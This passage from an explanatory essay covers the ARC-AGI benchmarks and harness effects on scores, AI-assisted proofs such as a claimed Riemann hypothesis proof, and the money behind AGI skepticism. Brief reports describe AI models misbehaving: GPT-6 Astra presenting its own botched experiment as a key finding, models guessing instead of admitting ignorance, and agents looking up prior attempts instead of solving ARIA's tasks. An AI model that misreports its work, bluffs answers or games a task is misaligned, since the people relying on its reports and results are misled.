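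Version 2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning for each puzzle. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0% and o3 scored 1–2%. Reasoning models then made rapid progress on version 2 too.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, believes that training on similar puzzles produced some of this progress. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the reasoning that succeeded. After the model has trained on millions of these puzzles, little in the private test puzzles is new to it.

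The foundation's evidence is a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning that referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are ARC's codes for the colors, but the prompt had not mentioned the codes or the name of the test. Gemini had clearly learned from ARC material, much of which is public, but the passage can't show how much this raised its score.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough for the player to work out the basic idea, and later levels combine several.

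The designers left out numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and checked that random play would almost never win a level after the first. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. Only 25 of the games are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately different, so training on copies of the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

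The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes,

score = (actions a good human player needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human figure earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for thinking longer.

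To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%. The best score at launch was 0.5%, so the models failed to finish most levels.

| Version | Launch | Scores near launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, puzzles | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 75.7% and 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
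| 2, harder puzzles | March 2025 | 0% (GPT-4.5); 1–2% (o3) | 24% (best entry in the 2025 competition, with limited computing power) |
| 3, games | March 2026 | 0.1% (Grok 4.20) to 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.43% (GPT-5.5); 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, by July); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on September 3, 2026. They came from the same model running in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use, what information carries over between requests and what happens when the history gets too long.

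With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized this arrangement in July. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses a long history instead of dropping the oldest moves.

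OpenAI had already shown that these two changes could make a large difference.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | 7.8% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a large gain within a few months. The harness can't explain all of Astra's success, because Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings on easier games.

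The better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, because a model that retains its plans needs fewer moves and less text. TNW reports that with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. That run should have had little private reasoning to keep, so the condensed history probably helped a good deal too.

Both scores depend partly on how many actions Astra took compared with a human standard, so they are not the percentage of games it won. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the standard would score about 63%. The standard comes from better-than-average players, so OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

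The foundation had a good reason to prefer a minimal harness: people can write their own strategies into a harness, and the score then partly measures their intelligence. In an early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games. It uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer, and letting a model keep its reasoning from a minute earlier hardly gives it an unfair advantage. The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant to whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies because it is the same for all of them.

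### Chollet's interpretation

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Chollet would not call Astra AGI because so far there were only benchmark scores, and Knoop also said there was not enough evidence. But after reading Astra's reasoning, Chollet described a new ability to build symbolic models of unfamiliar games on the fly, in a shorthand the model had invented, according to a blog post by the company Beam AI.

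Astra's success counts against a claim the foundation had made a few months earlier. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models work well only where they have plenty of knowledge about a field and exact feedback on their answers. The private games offer little of either. The argument could still hold if OpenAI trained Astra on huge numbers of similar games, as the foundation believes developers did with the puzzles. But the private games are much less like the public ones this time, and Chollet's description of Astra's reasoning suggests that the model was adapting.

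The result is still narrower than the foundation's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the games, nothing moves unless the player does, every level has a solution, and people can finish a whole game in about 20 minutes. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence divides skill by knowledge and experience, but the score counts only actions, so it doesn't account for what Astra learned in training. It also leaves out computing, which cost about $340 per game in the 99.9% run.

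Astra's learning also lasted only as long as each game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a system improves with repeated play. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for that kind of improvement, which continual learning would require.

Other broad measures differ on how large an advance Astra was. Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index of benchmarks in October. It scored 61 at launch on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

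### The same models at work

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a first round of tests in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% means that a model could take over the task. With any lower score, a person must find and fix the mistakes. In the November test that followed, no model met Epoch AI's staff standard on any task.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's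 graphic style to follow.

In the November round that Hong reported, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no higher than GPT-6 Astra in October, while Anthropic's best average rose from 65% to 82%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to detect what their output was missing.

The finding that no model passed any task understates AI's abilities, because Epoch had removed a task that AI could already do. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, models will keep failing the remaining ones even as they take over more of the work.

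The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by measuring the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This sixfold improvement came on work that is hard to mark automatically, so progress is not limited to tests that are easy to mark, but the agent still fell short on more than four-fifths of the projects.

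Models also vary widely in how well they recognize the limits of their knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge. But on questions it could not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time instead of saying it didn't know. In the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

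Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and admits ignorance on the other 16 questions, while the second, with a rate of 4%, gives about two wrong answers and admits ignorance on 38. Both would get the same accuracy score, but an employer would much prefer the second. Gemini's low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing with present methods, so guessing is weak evidence of a basic flaw in language models.

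Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, thinks AI's remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition, and says simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the main reason it still falls well behind people in some areas.

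### Whether skeptics move the goalposts

People who have followed ARC since 2019 might suspect that Chollet will always produce another test. In March 2026 a member of an internet forum predicted, in the thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, that Chollet would accuse companies of gaming version 3 and then release version 4. Another member, firestar464, replied that Chollet had never suggested otherwise, and that the idea was to keep making benchmarks until one measured reasoning well. The prediction was half right, since version 4 is coming but Chollet treated Astra's ability as real.

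The foundation had said openly that it would keep changing the test. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target". On this view, the series should end when designers can no longer find tasks that people learn easily but AI does not.

Introducing a new test after a system passes the old one is fair if the designers said in advance what passing meant and admit that the system passed. ARC Prize did both. It defined success on version 3 as matching human efficiency on private games that the system had never seen, and it says that Astra surpassed the human baseline. It also changed its rules in the models' favor. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from the Provider Adapter, although ARC Prize had planned to keep special harnesses off the official leaderboard.

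The stronger argument against the skeptics is how quickly models are closing the gaps. Language models took five years to do well on version 1 and less than six months on version 3. In each version, people who doubted AI tried to find tasks that were easy for humans and hard for machines. If they keep running out of such tasks this quickly, long timelines will be difficult to defend, even for someone who distrusts every individual score.

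Optimists also use loose standards for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the results on freelance projects are far below that. But *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Brockman described AGI at the launch of Astra as more of a mission or a spiritual concept. He also acknowledged that the old contract terms that depended on AGI no longer exist. Nadella's test of 10% economic growth is at least definite, and nobody can train a model to pass it.

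Version 4 may be harder to defend than the earlier versions. Knoop says the main remaining gap is invention, and that version 4 will focus on it. Earlier versions used tasks that ordinary people could learn within minutes, but few people ever invent an important new concept. If version 4 requires that, it will hold AI to a higher standard than any earlier version. If it requires only small inventions, such as devising a workable new game, the foundation can still check that ordinary people pass.

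## Whether AI can make new scientific discoveries

In March 2025, a year and a half before Knoop called invention the main remaining gap, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face made a similar argument about science in his essay *The Einstein AI model*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would soon fit a century of discoveries into 5 to 10 years. Wolf replied that he expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

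Wolf based his view partly on his own career. He had always been a top student, but when he started a PhD he turned out to be a mediocre researcher, because he could learn anything in a book but rarely thought of anything that was not in one. He concluded that exams and research call for different abilities. Copernicus had to contradict almost everything he had read to put the sun at the center. Biologists had long regarded CRISPR as part of bacteria's immune system when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed editing genes with it. AI benchmarks consist of hard questions with known answers, so in Wolf's view they measure how good a student a model is.

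Wolf thinks such shifts happen once or twice a year and that the rest of science is "mostly noise". At that rate, a century would include 100 to 200 of them, and Amodei's prediction would require 10 to 40 a year. But the count leaves out much useful work. A drug that chemists find by routine methods can save many lives without changing how anyone thinks about chemistry.

### Zahavy on the missing jump

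Wolf described the weakness without explaining why language models should have it. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026). He borrows a distinction between three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which a bag of beans can illustrate:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the beans in the bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
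- Induction infers a rule from many cases. Every bean drawn from the bag so far was white, so they are probably all white.
- Abduction infers an explanation for a surprising result. There are white beans on the table, and the bag holds white beans, so they probably came from the bag.

Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produces new basic assumptions in science.

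His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's law fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Einstein started from imagined scenes. A man falling from a roof does not feel his own weight, and someone in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor, as they would under gravity. Einstein inferred that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

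Zahavy grants that AI could do much of the later work. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, rejected them because of a mistake, and lost two years. Zahavy thinks a current model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly find such a mistake and derive the theory. It might also notice that Newton's idea of absolute time conflicts with the equations of electromagnetism. He doubts that it would think of the elevator thought experiment, since it has no experience of falling or being pushed. Like LeCun, he proposes a world model, in which a system could cut the elevator's cable and observe what happens.

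This is a good account of how Einstein found the theory, but it doesn't show that this was the only way to find it. A conflict between two theories is also a kind of error, and developers could train a system to look for such conflicts and repair them. Zahavy named Chollet's puzzles as a test of one part of abduction, finding a hidden rule from a few examples. Seven months later GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, so language models can now do much of that part. The games don't test the other part, thinking of a scene that needs explaining. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) still described models' capacity for abduction as "poorly understood" in July.

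### A model that knows nothing after 1911

As a direct test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Wolf had suggested a similar test in his essay, using a discovery that the model could not have read about.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) that draws on one in Nature, describes some early attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of the photon. Most of the time, the model imitated the language of old physics without understanding the phenomena. Hla had also given it the elevator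 thought experiment, the step that Zahavy considers hardest.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current models, because models trained on old text are so small. *Introducing talkie* presents the largest such model its developers knew of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. By LeCun's figure, a typical large model trains on about 77 times as much text. Talkie's developers were still working toward a model as good as GPT-3, which was released in 2020. TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has a cutoff close to the one Hassabis chose, but it has only about 7 billion weights.

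A success would also be hard to trust. Nick Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because historical collections contain wrong dates and stray later material. Collecting more text would make the model stronger but would also add more of these errors.

A further problem with the 1911 cutoff is that the training data would include the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907. A model could then pass by finding the right mathematics for Einstein's idea, which is roughly the part Zahavy thinks current models could do. Testing whether a model could come up with the idea itself would require training data that ends before 1907.

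### Four levels of discovery

"Discovery" covers several different achievements, and the disputes about AI are easier to follow if they are kept apart.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a forgotten result | Finding existing work and recognizing what it answers | Botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900 |
| Solving a stated problem | Reaching a goal that someone else has defined | Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s |
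| Posing a fruitful problem | Asking a new question whose answer turns out to matter | Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859 |
| Inventing a new framework | Replacing the concepts in which people ask the questions | Einstein's general relativity, 1915 |

The order reflects how much the discoverer has to supply, which doesn't always match how hard the work is. Riemann set aside the proof of his own hypothesis after a few brief attempts, and finding one took another 167 years. A hard problem may also force whoever solves it to invent new concepts. Wolf's doubts are about new questions and frameworks, and Zahavy's are about frameworks. Hassabis has a similar standard. According to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he thinks AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve existing ones.

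### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The website marked a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature.

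GPT-5 retrieved forgotten results, which is useful in mathematics because an old paper may state the same problem in different terms. The embarrassment came from presenting them as new solutions to open problems. A computer-checked proof would not have prevented the mistake, because a proof checker can confirm that an argument is correct but not that it is new.

In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Seven months before that, it had only found existing answers to Erdős's problems. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, Science and Technology Daily reports. He said that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, although it still combined ideas already in the literature. Mullainathan is not an AI enthusiast, since he worked on the study of the model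 that could predict orbits without learning Newton's law.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If each number were prime by chance with that probability, the count of primes up to n would typically differ from its expected value by about √n. The hypothesis is that the actual count never differs from the expected value by much more than √n, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

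AI had already proved a weaker version, which allows errors of about n<sup>7/8</sup>. There are about 18 sextillion primes below 10<sup>24</sup>. Leaving aside smaller factors, the weaker result limits the error in estimating that number to about a sextillion, and the full hypothesis limits it to about a trillion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the weaker result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

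On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalization that governs, for example, how evenly the primes divide among those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and there is no ordinary paper that a mathematician could read from beginning to end.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four things had to be true:

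1. The formal statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted this statement for Lean's public library of mathematics, long before the proof.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the vetted statement.
4. Independent proof checkers accept every step.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes, whereas finding it had taken about six weeks.

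The human contribution is clearer here than in most cases because Alpöge described it in a letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for simpler objects called function fields. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on counting how many times a function equals zero at the same point, and this count has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed how to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and suggested a length for the chain that Alpöge found astonishing. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

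The result solves a stated problem, perhaps the most famous in mathematics. It also weakens Wolf's complaint that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains a new framework, because people first have to understand it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves. A shorter version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, already exists, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

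### Yang–Mills theory and exotic spheres

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had relied on it for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Finding that proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is proving the "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

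OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the existence half of the Yang-Mills existence and mass gap problem on October 26, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues on the committee wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. OpenAI's presentation did not make clear how much came from the literature, as with the Erdős problems, but this time the main result was new. The mass gap half was still open in late November.

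In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The conjecture says that any four-dimensional space that can be stretched into a sphere without tearing can also be turned into one smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible, and Lean has checked the main result.

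One counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, but this one was very hard to find. Mathematicians had proposed many candidates over the decades and later showed that several were ordinary spheres. The idea of an exotic sphere also came from a person, John Milnor, who discovered the first ones, in seven dimensions, in 1956. Both OpenAI results therefore solve problems that people had already stated. The existence proof is about physics, but it shows that a known theory is sound rather than proposing a new one, so Zahavy would probably count it as deduction.

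Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that researchers had begun using Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing an explanation that people could follow. This works well for establishing who solved a problem first, but less well for judging whether the solution contains ideas that others can build on.

### Proteins and physics

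In mathematics a program can check the answer, but most of science requires experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how general-purpose GPT-6 models used reasoning and code to design new proteins, a task researchers usually give to specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets, though specialized models helped supply sequences and pick candidates.

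About 11% of the protein designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). At that rate, testing 20 designs would give a laboratory a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, if each design has the same independent chance. AI was again solving a problem that people had set, because they chose the targets and defined success as binding. But the result extends AI's record beyond tasks that a computer can mark. A binding protein can be the start of a drug, though a drug must also be safe and work in the body, which the experiments did not test.

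Theoretical physics has produced two more ambitious results. One concerns the Standard Model of particle physics. Physicists often calculate on a grid of points instead of in continuous space, but nobody had managed to put the complete Standard Model on one. VentureBeat reports that Nathaniel Craig, a physicist and visiting scientist at OpenAI, supplied a strategy for doing this and that GPT-6 Astra did most of the detailed proof work. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", and important questions about it remain open.

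The closest thing to a new framework is a paper on quantum gravity by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI. Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens of work by GPT-6 Astra to develop a quantum version of general relativity for empty space, built from intersecting cones of light. The theory is supposed to reproduce the standard formula for black hole entropy and, in the right conditions, Einstein's equations.

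Physicists are still disputing the paper, and no proof checker can settle whether a theory describes the real world. Any quantum theory of gravity has to reproduce those known formulas, so failing to do so would have ruled this one out. But Chandrasekaran and Astra both knew the formulas in advance, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than a successful new prediction. Even if the theory is right, the goal was not new, since physicists have wanted a quantum theory of gravity for most of a century. It would also take careful study of the records to establish whether the central idea came from Chandrasekaran or from Astra.

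### How much the human guides matter

In the cases where we know what the expert and the AI each contributed, the expert chose the problem and suggested an approach. VentureBeat concludes that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the results. A skeptic can go further and argue that the expert's suggestion is the real discovery. There are countless ways to approach the Riemann hypothesis, nearly all of them hopeless, and Alpöge steered Claude toward one that worked.

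Alpöge's letter gives this argument some support, since it attributes the plan to a human. But it also describes Claude as having "far outpaced me near the finish line", and many mathematicians with good plans had failed to prove the hypothesis. The person guiding the AI does not always have to be an established expert either. A 16-year-old high school student solved some of November's combinatorial conjectures with an AI system she had designed and ran on a laptop. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI almost simultaneously published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about how hard it is to compute certain formulas. This coincidence would be less likely if the proofs had depended mainly on one person's rare insight, although both companies employ strong mathematicians and could have been following the same recent advances.

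To measure the value of the guidance, a company could give the same model the same problem many times, include the expert's suggestion in half of the attempts, and compare the success rates. Until someone does this on problems of comparable difficulty, anecdotes about guided models can't show that the guidance was essential.

Another doubt is that the public may be seeing only the problems that happened to suit AI, because companies publicize their successes. The Riemann hypothesis is a good counterexample. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that for decades before the proof, people had named it as the result that would signal very capable AI. Forecasters also expected a solution to take longer. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted one in the 2040s in July 2026, and in 2035 a week before the proof.

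### The skeptics after the proofs

The 2026 proofs are weaker evidence against the skeptics than they may appear, because several skeptics had already made an exception for mathematics. LeCun had exempted mathematics and programming as fields of predictable sequences. The protein designs may also fit this exception, since a protein is a chain made from 20 kinds of amino acids. But as the exception covers more fields, the weakness of language models in the remaining ones matters less.

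Wolf wrote in a postscript to his essay that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but that this would not count as a paradigm shift. His prediction looks half right, although a proof of 17 million lines is not elegant. In June 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that models predict the most likely thing, whereas great discoveries and works of art are "the most interesting" thing. He said that inventing Go was a harder achievement than winning at it.

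This is a fair distinction, but his explanation of it is less convincing now than when he gave it. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result, however unlikely the steps that led to it. Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain amazed Alpöge because a human expert would not have expected it.

Zahavy's position also largely stands. He had conceded that AI was rapidly mastering formal proof, and he limited his proposal to the physical sciences, where theories have to describe the world. He thought mathematicians might also need to make jumps, but would draw on a different kind of experience. If Claude's ideas in the Riemann proof turn out to be such jumps, then language models made them without physical experience, and his claim would hold only for physics.

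Chollet has changed his view more than the others, since the ability he recognized in GPT-6 Astra, modeling unfamiliar games, is a small version of what a scientist does. But the next ARC test focuses on invention, which is close to the issue over which Wolf started the dispute.

### Evidence for new questions and new frameworks

By December 2026 AI had retrieved forgotten results and solved stated problems, including some that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It had also solved stated problems in laboratory science, though its record there is more limited. Nobody has yet shown that an AI posed a problem that specialists found important enough to take up, and the one prominent candidate for a new framework is unconfirmed. Epoch AI's finding that models tend to reuse existing ideas in ordinary research tasks is consistent with this. This may matter less for automated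 AI research, because many improvements to AI are solutions to stated problems.

The lack of AI-posed problems is weak evidence that AI can't pose them. Models able to do research-level mathematics are only months old, and it can take decades to recognize a good question. Researchers could find out sooner by having AI systems and mathematicians each propose open problems, hiding who wrote which, and counting how many of each group's problems other specialists choose to work on over the next two years. If the AI's problems attracted as much work and led to as many further results as the mathematicians' problems, Wolf's central claim would be wrong.

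A test of whether AI can discover new frameworks should use laws that no one has written about, which avoids the leaks that affect the 1911 test. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built simulated worlds with hidden rules, which an AI must discover by experiment. Some agents tried to look up earlier attempts instead of rediscovering the rules, so the designers have to block such shortcuts. Einstein had to decide for himself that a theory that worked almost perfectly needed replacing. Even a perfect score would not show that an AI can do this, because the task makes clear from the start that there are unknown rules to find.

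The most convincing evidence would be an experiment that confirmed a surprising prediction of a theory proposed by an AI. Confirmation could take years. In 1919, four years after Einstein finished general relativity, astronomers first measured the bending of starlight that it predicts. On that schedule, a theory that an AI proposed in 2027 would get its first confirmation in 2031, two or three years after the date by which Hassabis expects AGI.

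## Commercial and institutional motives behind the skepticism

Many of the skeptics have money at stake. LeCun has to persuade investors that language models are not enough, and when Nadella dismissed announcements of AGI in 2025, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights through such an announcement. People who expect AGI soon often own shares in the companies trying to build it.

### Founders who need money for another method

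A new laboratory cannot outspend OpenAI, so its founder needs to explain why a different method could win. For AMI Labs, that explanation was LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors included NVIDIA, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

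Sutskever's doubts about scaling help Safe Superintelligence in the same way. Globes puts the company's funding at $7 billion, a little below FutureSearch's estimate, and NVIDIA's investment at about $5 billion. It also reports that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. Chollet has a further conflict of interest. He and Knoop co-founded both the foundation behind the ARC tests and Ndea, which is developing an alternative to language models.

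A founder benefits from saying that the usual method will fail, which is different from saying that AGI is far off. Venture funds usually have to return money to investors in about ten years, so the best pitch is that AGI is fairly close, but only by the founder's method. Chollet's estimate of about 2030 fits this pitch well. LeCun's minimum of a decade does not, and he gave it before he had a company to fund.

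The size of these investments is also weak evidence of whether the investors agree with the founders, because a large enough potential return could justify funding LeCun even to someone who thinks he is almost certainly wrong. AMI Labs' investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before adding their own money, so they received about 23% of it. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worthless, they would break even on average with about a 1 in 220 chance of success, ignoring later share issues and the years of waiting.

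### Companies that sell to businesses

IBM sells software and consulting that help companies use AI cheaply, and it is not trying to build the most capable model. It loses business when customers spend their money on AI hardware instead. IBM would benefit if customers believed the argument of its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, that giant data centers will never pay for themselves.

Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France train their own language models with much less money than OpenAI, and sell them largely to businesses and governments that want control over their data. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told the newspaper in 2025 that current technology was not enough to reach AGI.

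The belief that AGI is remote suits the business of all three companies, but either the belief or the business could have come first. Executives who think AGI is remote have good reason to sell modest, useful products, and those already selling such products have good reason to say it is remote.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had the most specific motive, because its contract with OpenAI excluded AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Microsoft would have had no commercial rights to AGI once OpenAI had it.

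A great deal of money therefore depended on the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. The definition in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle a commercial dispute, so OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test in 2023 and added a panel of independent experts in October 2025.

| Terms | Test for AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
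|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's own judgment | Commercial rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in total profits | Commercial rights to the AGI system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, access to OpenAI's research methods, and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| Since April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The October 2025 agreement had already reduced the danger to Microsoft, which could keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives that share as 20%.

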